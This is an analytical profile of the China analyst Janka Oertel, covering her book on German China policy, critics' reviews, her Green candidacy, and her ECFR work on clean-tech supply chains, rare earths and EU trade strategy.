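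In the interview she suggested ranking shortages by how soon they would hurt. If antibiotics ran out and parents could not treat their children, the government would face immediate pressure. Six months without new solar panels would be bad for the energy transition, but nobody would riot. She also disagreed with the German government's wish to leave de-risking to industry. She said a company can judge its own exposure, but it is a politician's job to decide what is good for Germany or Europe.

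Oertel argued that the carmakers who feared losing the Chinese market were losing it anyway. People often asked her where else Volkswagen was supposed to sell 40 per cent of its cars. She replied that such questions assumed Chinese growth of 5 to 8 per cent and a rising German share, whereas she expected growth of 2 to 3 per cent and a shrinking share. She therefore thought companies should look for other markets while they were still strong. German companies' share of the Chinese market has been falling fast, which supports her on timing but leaves open which markets could replace China.

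Oertel acknowledged that de-risking would hurt, and she complained that the official language about it let Germans believe a small adjustment would be enough. She did not estimate the cost, but she warned that it might fall unfairly on poorer EU members. She argued that Germany can afford to subsidise chip factories on its own soil and they cannot, so national de-risking could weaken the Union it should protect. She suggested that German taxpayers might do more for Europe's security by supporting a factory in Poland or Lithuania, but did not explain how a German government could win an election with that policy.

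### Beliefs or interests?

The book was well received by people who already wanted a harder line. In *Bücher des Jahres* (2023), Internationale Politik's survey of the year's best books, Thorsten Benner, who had attacked Berlin's handling of Huawei years before, called it required reading, especially for those who still had illusions. Krause praised Oertel for her frankness and for avoiding theoretical formulas, and hoped that the board of the chemicals company BASF, which was investing billions in China, would read her. Krause went further than Oertel, writing that Beijing was preparing for an early war with the United States, whereas she had told Randeria that it was preparing for a possible war, and not necessarily one of its choosing.

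Andreas Fulda, a political scientist at the University of Nottingham, wrote the most searching review. He called the book important and highly welcome and agreed with many of its recommendations. But he thought that by blaming everybody, Oertel held nobody responsible. She mentions Merkel, who governed for 16 years, only three times and in passing. She does not mention Frank-Walter Steinmeier, twice Merkel's foreign minister and an advocate of closer ties with autocracies, or the Asia-Pacific Committee of German Business, which, according to Fulda, had shaped German China policy since 1993.

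Fulda also wanted Oertel to examine the policy of change through trade directly. In her first chapter, she criticises its assumptions as part of a story the West told about the superiority of its own system. Fulda replied that not everyone shared this view, since journalists, opposition politicians and representatives of smaller companies had disputed the policy for years. He wanted to know why nobody listened to them. He would have added case studies, such as the collapse of Germany's solar manufacturers after 2012 and the Chinese takeover of the robot maker Kuka.

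The omissions are more surprising given her preface, where she describes an unwritten rule in Berlin's think tanks against judging decision-makers' performance. She says there that "a little activism" is the least one can expect of researchers when China policy may be heading for a crash. Fulda found that she mostly kept to the rule herself. The exception he noted was a mild rebuke to Chancellor Olaf Scholz for attacking unnamed people who preach decoupling. He allowed that her restraint might be tactical, to let politicians change their minds without losing face.

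Oertel does not seem to have answered Fulda in print. Her other statements address a small part of his complaint. In the interview she named Schmidt and Merkel, and called Merkel's 2019 speech in Wuhan "awfully out of touch". Tipping Point's undated conversation with her is titled *No change through trade*, which is the verdict Fulda had looked for. Neither the interview nor the conversation tests the policy against its results or examines who gained from it.

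The disagreement matters because better information should correct a policy caused by mistaken beliefs, but information alone will change little if the profits of powerful companies caused the policy. Oertel's own account of 2023 supports Fulda's explanation. She told Democracy in Question? that Scholz's government understood the problem well enough, but that heavy pressure from industry to keep things as they were "for just a little bit longer" made it harder to act.

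*Can Germany Find a Better China Strategy?* (Laha 2025), an essay for *China Books Review*, provides similar evidence from Merkel's time. It compares Oertel's book with a later one by Fulda and with a memoir by Christoph Heusgen, Merkel's foreign policy adviser. Heusgen recounts that Merkel admonished Xi in Berlin in 2014 over his aggressive foreign policy, and that Xi saw China as having always been the hegemon in Asia. Merkel can hardly have believed after that that China would be content with second place, but she continued to promote trade.

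Laha writes that Fulda blames Germany's entanglements with China, while Oertel blames its assumptions. He takes more interest than Fulda does in Oertel's explanation of why Germans and Americans differ. The usual explanation is that both see the same threat, but the United States has different stakes because it is a Pacific power. Oertel argues that Germany does not see the same threat, because it lacks the expertise and came to the question late. In support, Laha points out that the Bundestag has nothing like the commissions that have reported to Congress on China since 2000. In 2023 the governing coalition voted down a Christian Democratic proposal for a commission on de-risking.

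By the time Laha's essay appeared in March 2025, Donald Trump was back in office and at odds with Europe over Ukraine. Oertel had warned that Beijing wanted to separate Europe from the United States, and her proposals relied on Washington wanting to keep its allies. Laha thought some Europeans who had always wanted to hedge against America might now feel vindicated and even turn to China.

### The case for a milder view

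None of these reviewers thought Oertel was too pessimistic about China. Some politicians have defended a milder view, though they were not writing about her. According to Laha, Merkel defends close trade with China in her memoir *Freedom* and sees little difference between de-risking and decoupling. Merkel writes that striking the right balance takes negotiating skill, and that no country can solve a global problem alone. The left-wing politician Gregor Gysi, who recommended another book in the survey to which Benner contributed, complained that the German debate on China was too simple. He wanted it to move beyond charges of autocracy and dictatorship while remaining critical.

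Playing devil's advocate, Randeria asked Oertel why China should not want control of the seas around it. Oertel agreed that this was legitimate, as was a global army for a country with global interests, and she herself raised the comparison with America's 800 foreign bases. She also said that China felt under siege, "whether that is realistic or not". A critic could argue that if Beijing arms and stockpiles out of fear, Western export controls and talk of threats may confirm the fear and bring on the confrontation they are meant to prevent. Oertel recognised this danger in proposing better military channels between Washington and Beijing, but her proposal does not remove it.

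She would reply that Europe has to deal with the effects whatever the motive. Chinese goods that help Russia's army do harm in Ukraine even if Beijing supplies them only to secure its border. This argument is persuasive on Russia, where the effects are already visible. On Taiwan and China's wider ambitions, much depends on intentions that neither she nor her critics can observe, so Merkel's preference for keeping ties open is a reasonable but risky bet.

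### The Green candidacy

Oertel had been a member of the German Greens since 2011. In November 2023 she applied for a place on the party's list for the 2024 European election. Delegates were to choose the list at a party conference in Karlsruhe. She no longer wanted to watch events from an academic distance or comment on them in talk shows. She told the delegates that scholars have a particular responsibility in extraordinary times to be political "in the best sense", and that the next five years would decide whether Europe could defend its freedom, prosperity and security.

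Oertel is blunter in her application letter to party delegates than in her interviews. She describes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as a new authoritarian axis under Xi's leadership, opposed to everything the Greens fight for. In her conversation with Randeria, she had carefully separated what Beijing wanted from what Moscow did. An application has little room for such distinctions, but the contrast shows that an analyst gives up some precision by campaigning.

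It was a bad year for newcomers to seek a place on the Green list. Table.Media's *Green European list* (2023), published three days before the party began voting on the list, forecast contested ballots for places and heavy losses in the European election. Oertel did not get a place, and her name is not among the 40 Green candidates in *Die Wahlbewerberinnen und Wahlbewerber aus der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2024), the register published by Die Bundeswahlleiterin, the federal returning officer. Two sitting members, Terry Reintke and Sergey Lagodinsky, headed the list. Oertel stayed at ECFR and ran the Asia programme for two more years.

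Her plans were public before the vote. Fulda knew of them when he wrote his review, and ended by asking whether the book was also a kind of political manifesto. The question is fair, since a candidate gains from a well-publicised book and has reasons to spare future colleagues. Omid Nouripour, then co-leader of the Greens, recommended it in the same survey as Benner. He praised its careful distinction between reducing dependence on China and necessary cooperation with it, especially on climate. His account makes the book sound gentler than Oertel's own description to Randeria, in which climate partnership was close to "a fake argument".

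The content of her work gives less cause to suspect partisan bias. She and Norbert Röttgen, a Christian Democrat, had both argued for excluding Huawei, and her criticism of German policy in 2023 was aimed at a coalition that included her own party. It is also common for people who advise politicians to belong to a party, and readers can take a membership into account when it is public. Having sought a seat through her party, Oertel can still be right about China, but she can no longer present herself as politically neutral, and her preface suggests that she had stopped wanting to.

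### Interviews and podcasts

Although tired of commenting, Oertel continued to do it often. On 20 September 2023 she recorded ECFR's *The end of Germany's China illusion* (2023), a podcast with the think tank's director, Mark Leonard, on what China wants and what Europeans get wrong about it. That December, The Wire China, an English-language business magazine, published a long conversation with her about the book. Coverage in English mattered for her reach because the book had not been translated into English by March 2025. Laha expected Fulda's book to have far more influence abroad than hers simply because he had written it in English.

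In September 2024, Oertel, still head of ECFR's Asia programme, explained Europe's China policy to an Indian audience on the podcast *Interpreting India*. By then, German concern was shifting from what Beijing might do in a crisis to the damage Chinese industry was already doing to German factories. Oertel and Andrew Small discussed how China's industrial rise was undermining the German economy in an ECFR podcast, *Germany's second China shock*.

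## Industry, clean technology and the DARE* project, since late 2025

In 2025 Oertel's main subject became the damage Chinese industry was doing to European factories. ECFR launched DARE* that year while she was still running the Asia programme. She moved to a new post as distinguished policy fellow in ECFR's European Power programme to lead the project. Andrew Small came from GMF to succeed her as Asia director. He had also been the first China fellow at IDEA, the in-house advisory hub of Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. The handover came late in the year, and a paper Oertel published in November still listed her as Asia director. In late 2026 ECFR's profile listed the fellowship and DARE* as her current work.

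DARE* stands for the four objectives ECFR set out at the launch: to diversify Europe's partners, advance its interests, reclaim competitiveness and engage new coalitions. The project is meant to propose ways to make clean-technology supply chains harder to use as a weapon and to find new trading partners, particularly in the Global South. It also tries to bring together people who seldom work with each other, such as security officials, industrial strategists, business and climate advocates.

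### A gap in confidence

Oertel's fullest statement of this period is *Fighting Spirit* (2025), written for the Dahrendorf Programme at St Antony's College, Oxford. She argues that Europeans think the balance of power has moved much further towards China than the economic data suggest. She accepts that China's economic, technological and military advances are real. But in her view the gap closed because Beijing became willing to use the coercive tools it had built over a decade, and because Europeans lost confidence in themselves. Chinese opinion of Europe fell too. She cites a 2023 ECFR poll in which two-thirds of Chinese respondents expected the EU to fall apart within 20 years.

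Oertel argues that China pretends to be stronger than it is, and lists a crumbling property sector, heavy provincial debt, youth unemployment and a lack of confidence among consumers and investors. Beijing put its money into mining, processing and manufacturing and did little for household incomes, so its factories depend on foreign buyers. She calls this "a gamble". In the first half of 2025 China sold over a fifth less to the United States than a year earlier but about 10 per cent more to Europe, and Germany's sales to China fell by nearly 15 per cent. Europe had become the outlet for goods that Americans no longer bought, and Oertel concludes that losing easy access to the European market would be a serious problem for Beijing.

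She then describes two futures. On the "fatalist" path, Europe settles into an economic order that China dominates. Chinese companies take over European makers of cars, machinery and medicines or draw them into joint ventures, and Europe follows rules made elsewhere. Oertel admits that this path has attractions, such as cheaper wind and solar farms, at least in the short run. On the other path, Europe accepts "full-scale competition" and uses access to its market to win.

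### Testing the figures

Oertel uses International Monetary Fund data for 2024 to compare the economies of the EU's 27 members ($19.4 trillion) and China ($18.7 trillion). She adds Britain's $3.6 trillion to widen Europe's lead, although the EU no longer controls British trade policy.

These figures use market exchange rates. At purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in China, the order is reversed, and China's economy was roughly a third larger than the EU's in 2024. Market rates suit her argument about Europe as a customer, because Chinese exporters are paid at those rates. They are a weaker guide to how many turbines or missiles each side can build at home, because wages and materials cost less in China. Oertel's paper covers industrial and military capacity as well as market access, and the market-rate figures overstate Europe's capacity relative to China's.

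Her growth figures are also open to dispute. She sets the official Chinese rate of about 5 per cent against "international estimates" for 2024 of around 2 per cent, which makes the EU's 1 per cent look "not terrible", but her note cites only one estimate, from Rhodium Group. The IMF, her source for the size of the economy, also put China's growth that year at about 5 per cent. EUISS (2026), the EU's institute for security studies, more cautiously says that growth in 2025 may have been lower than the official 5 per cent. It expects growth to drop below 2.5 per cent in less than ten years and to around 1 per cent after 2035.

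Her claim that China is slowing is well supported, but there is less support for the claim that growth has already fallen to 2 per cent. Even at that rate, China would have grown twice as fast as the EU. A weak economy also does not necessarily make Beijing easier to pressure. A country that cannot sell its goods at home has more to lose if Europe closes its market, but also more reason to retaliate.

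### What she wants Europe to do

The recommendations in *Fighting Spirit* go well beyond de-risking. Oertel wants export restrictions on advanced technology and closer scrutiny of research collaboration with China. She would also exclude Chinese companies completely from sectors in which Europe still has, or wants, competitive industries, including wind energy, grid technology, electric vehicles, telecommunications equipment, and some machinery and medical devices. In 2020 she thought it reasonable to replace Huawei's equipment as it wore out. Now she suggests that countries with money to spend, such as Germany, replace their 5G technology and offer tax incentives for switching out solar inverters, the devices that convert a panel's output for the grid.

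She connects this to the war in Ukraine. In summer 2025 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, that China would not let Russia lose. Oertel proposes limiting market access for important Chinese export sectors partly to find out whether Beijing has a "pain threshold" for its support of Moscow.

After exclusion, the second step in her plan is to remove the barriers between EU countries. She cites an estimate by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, that these barriers work like duties of 64 per cent on industrial equipment and 95 per cent on metals. Europeans could abolish them on their own, and she calls keeping them "the definition of self-harm". Abroad, she wants a wide zone of countries with common rules on market principles and state aid, even if that means going beyond existing world trade rules.

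The paper ends by calling all this "a question of will". That understates the difficulty, because each internal barrier protects some company or profession that will defend it. Oertel also does not estimate the cost of excluding Chinese suppliers, nor did she estimate the cost of de-risking in her 2023 book.

*Fighting Spirit* treats artificial intelligence as part of the same industrial contest. Oertel thinks Europeans could gradually get used to Chinese AI in cars, hospital management, medical diagnosis and data storage if European products fail and Europeans come to distrust American technology as much as Chinese. She proposes common rules for AI-powered applications, including smart devices and energy infrastructure, with cybersecurity criteria strict enough to give non-Chinese companies an opening. She also lists semiconductors, aircraft parts, and specialist optical and laser equipment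 among the few imports China still depends on.

### Rare earths

A few months before *Fighting Spirit*, China had demonstrated its own leverage. On 4 April 2025, days after President Trump raised tariffs, Beijing began to require export licences for several rare earths and for magnets. Rare earths are metals used, among other things, in the permanent magnets of electric motors, wind turbines and weapons. European companies buy these metals and magnets almost exclusively from China.

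Oertel responded in a short policy alert, ECFR's *Lethal weapon* (2025), timed for Wang's visit to Brussels, Berlin and Paris in early July. She wrote that American tariffs were serious but Chinese export restrictions "could be lethal". To get a licence, companies had to disclose their customers, products and production methods. She argued that Beijing was gathering economic intelligence that would let it target later restrictions more precisely. In return for easing the restrictions, Beijing wanted the EU to drop its tariffs on Chinese electric cars, admit more Chinese investment and stop investigating Chinese subsidies.

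She thought Beijing had judged the pressure well, applying enough to make companies comply but too little to unite governments. She therefore wanted France and Germany to back the Commission openly before the EU-China summit later that month. The alert warns that giving in would invite further bullying but does not name any countermeasure Europe should threaten.

Beijing widened the controls in October, then suspended the new round for a year after Trump met Xi Jinping on 30 October. The April rules stayed largely in place. According to ECFR's *Beijing hold'em*, a paper by Tobias Gehrke and Nina Schmelzer, the EU did not craft the truce or help negotiate its extension.

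A second paper from the EU's institute (EUISS, 2026) found that the sharp cut in Chinese raw-material exports had "drastically weakened" the position of Europe, the United States and others towards China. This supports Oertel's alarm of July 2025. It is harder to reconcile with her argument in November 2025 that the power gap is largely a matter of perception, because a lack of magnets stops factories regardless of perceptions.

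An article on China-US Focus, a Hong Kong-based website, rejects von der Leyen's charge, which Oertel had endorsed, that Beijing used rare earths for "blackmail". It argues that Western firms gave up mining because it was dirty and unprofitable, and that Chinese companies filled the gap. It also criticises the Commission for condemning China while keeping quiet about American pressure on Europe. This history does not answer Oertel's objection to the licences, which concerns how Beijing uses its position rather than how it gained it. But it suggests that, to become independent, Europeans would have to pay for mines and refineries that private investors once abandoned.

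### A narrower kind of free trade

If Europe closes part of its market to China, it needs other trading partners. The EU signed a trade agreement with the Mercosur countries (Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay) in January 2026, after 25 years of talks. In ECFR's *EU-Mercosur deal*, Oertel welcomed the agreement but told free traders that their usual case for it no longer convinced anyone. Voters who see trade with China closing factories will not believe that trade always brings growth.

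Her alternative is "as-free-as-possible trade". Europe should admit that it has never practised completely free trade, as the exceptions for its farmers in the Mercosur deal show, and should offer partners such as India "good enough" agreements. It should also set high barriers against China and other non-market economies. Oertel argues that this protects competition, and she finds it almost ironic that people who oppose monopolies want to stay fully open to a monopolist. She also wants free traders to lead in completing the single market, including in defence, steel and agriculture.

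The argument gives supporters of open markets a reason other than security to accept limits on China. It leaves open the practical questions of who decides which economies count as non-market and whether European industries would use the label to keep out competitors they merely dislike.

Oertel also wrote that the EU was one of the few large markets able to conclude good enough deals. The European Parliament soon cast doubt on that by voting 334 to 324 to postpone ratification of the Mercosur trade agreement until the EU's Court of Justice had ruled on it. The ruling could take up to two years, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The European Union’s Trade Deal with Mercosur*. *The Mercosur deal tests Europe’s geoeconomic ambition* (2026), from the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, observes that domestic politics in the EU had not adjusted to the geopolitical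 stakes.

### The turbines at Kangbao

In *Secure and controllable*, a 2026 article published by ECFR, Oertel argues that Chinese utilities are removing European technology from critical infrastructure on security grounds while Chinese suppliers try to expand across Europe. She opens with a June 2025 tender in which a Chinese state-owned utility invited bids to replace the control systems of 67 wind turbines at Kangbao, in Hebei province. The existing systems worked and were not outdated, but their controllers came from Europe. Oertel concludes that Europeans should treat Beijing's risk assessments as a guide to their own vulnerabilities.

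There were other cases like Kangbao. *Designed out*, a study by OSW, a Warsaw institute for eastern studies, examined 1,686 procurement documents from China's wind sector. It identified 293 procurements that required Chinese technology, 251 of them to replace foreign parts in wind farms already running. The wind farms concerned have a capacity of about 42.4 gigawatts, more than all of Spain's wind farms combined. The number of such procurements rose from 49 in 2024 to 108 in 2025. Only 61 named the foreign supplier, but together they listed 15 companies of European origin, including Siemens, Vestas and ABB.

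OSW regards 293 as a minimum, because Chinese platforms often delete old notices or hide the technical details. It also notes that a tender shows what a buyer wanted, not whether the work was done. The researchers searched for terms such as "import substitution", so the sample doesn't show what share of all Chinese wind purchases exclude foreigners. It does show that the policy reaches well beyond one province.

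It is less certain that Beijing's behaviour is a good guide to real danger. Chinese rules tell grid operators to prefer "secure and trustworthy" technology, and ECFR's *How China could crash Europe’s energy grid* describes the country's cybersecurity rules as a de facto trade barrier that shuts out Western inverters. If the rules are partly protectionist, China may be replacing some European controllers just to give the business to Chinese firms. Europe could still restrict Chinese suppliers on grounds of reciprocity, but a claim that a particular component is dangerous needs its own technical evidence.

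The other half of Oertel's comparison varies by technology. Three of the largest Chinese wind suppliers together accounted for less than 1 per cent of Europe's installed wind capacity in 2024, according to Carbon Brief. In solar power, Chinese suppliers already provide the vast majority of Europe's inverters. S&P Global reports that in April 2026 the Commission barred EU-funded projects from using inverters and battery conversion systems from "high-risk" countries, starting that November for projects connected to the grid.

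Some in the industry want to go further. In November 2026 Henrik Andersen, head of the Danish turbine maker Vestas, called on Europe to say "no thank you" to Chinese components containing software in critical infrastructure. His company would profit from such a rule. MarineLink's *Vestas CEO Calls For EU Crackdown On Chinese Software* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry has threatened strong countermeasures if the EU adopts the revised Cybersecurity Act.

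### The case for buying Chinese

MERICS's *Germany and China in the cleantech sector*, based on a survey of German views, calls Chinese products essential for European decarbonisation. It recommends that Germany keep promoting trade and investment where both sides gain, and reserve stricter rules for critical technologies and their key components. Europe aims to more than double its offshore wind capacity by 2030 but, as Semafor notes, faces supply bottlenecks. Supporters of Chinese turbine makers say investment by these companies would ease the bottlenecks, add competition and lower costs.

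In a 2024 ECFR paper on the trade-off, Lipke, Oertel and O'Sullivan argued that politicians must define a tolerable level of dependence and tell voters what the choice involves. They also wanted Europeans to decide immediately whether they trust Chinese companies to be the backbone of the green transition. In *Fighting Spirit*, Oertel also warns that Chinese companies could control prices once most foreign competitors had gone. She concedes that competition among Chinese producers would still push down the cost of wind and solar farms, which weakens the warning.

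Her answer is most convincing for equipment that someone can operate remotely. An installed solar panel keeps producing power whatever Beijing does, but a manufacturer with remote access to inverters or turbine controls could disrupt the supply. The cost of acting also differs. Keeping Chinese turbines out of Europe now means giving up possible future savings, while replacing installed inverters means paying for inverters twice. A ban on everything Chinese would be hard to justify on these grounds, which support the MERICS proposal for different rules in different industries more than the blanket exclusions in *Fighting Spirit*.

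European governments also have different interests. ECFR's *Don't look down*, published in January 2026, found that their willingness to support clean-technology firms depends on how strong those firms are at home, how much influence older industries have and how exposed the country is to Chinese competition. Business and political leaders broadly agree that China is an economic challenge but disagree on its scale, which has held back the kind of coalition that DARE* is trying to build.

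### The risk of escalation

Many European governments prefer to avoid confronting China because it could hurt them quickly. In January 2026 Beijing banned exports of minerals and materials to Japan after the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan. Oertel replies that restraint also harms Europe, because it loses industry while it waits and Beijing learns that threats work.

Gehrke and Schmelzer developed this reply into a strategy. Schmelzer works on DARE*, and Oertel commented on drafts. Gehrke and Schmelzer recommend that the EU "escalate to negotiate", and they rank possible measures on a scale from 1 (private warnings) to 10 (near-total decoupling). They argue that de-risking alone is too slow and that nobody can predict every weak point. Few people had thought of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch chipmaker, before the shutdown of one of its packaging plants in China disrupted car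 production around the world. Gehrke and Schmelzer acknowledge that their measures could bring retaliation, shortages and inflation, and would hurt some EU member states more than others. They leave governments to decide which measures are worth these risks.

The American example supports both sides. Gehrke and Schmelzer credit Washington's quick counter-escalation for the truce of October 2025. Oertel writes in *Fighting Spirit* that China's rare-earth controls forced Washington to de-escalate its tariff war. Both may be right, in which case escalation won the Americans a pause but also showed them how much they depended on Chinese rare earths.

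Europe would be in a weaker position than the United States because its strongest leverage, restricting imports, works slowly. *Beijing hold’em* says that import restrictions can take much longer to work than export controls, and that they need other markets to take similar action. A lack of magnets, by contrast, can stop a car factory within weeks. EUISS calls Europe's leverage over China "limited but real", which seems fair. To use that leverage as Oertel proposes, Europe would first need enough stocks or alternative suppliers to outlast the first round of retaliation, and in 2025 it had neither.
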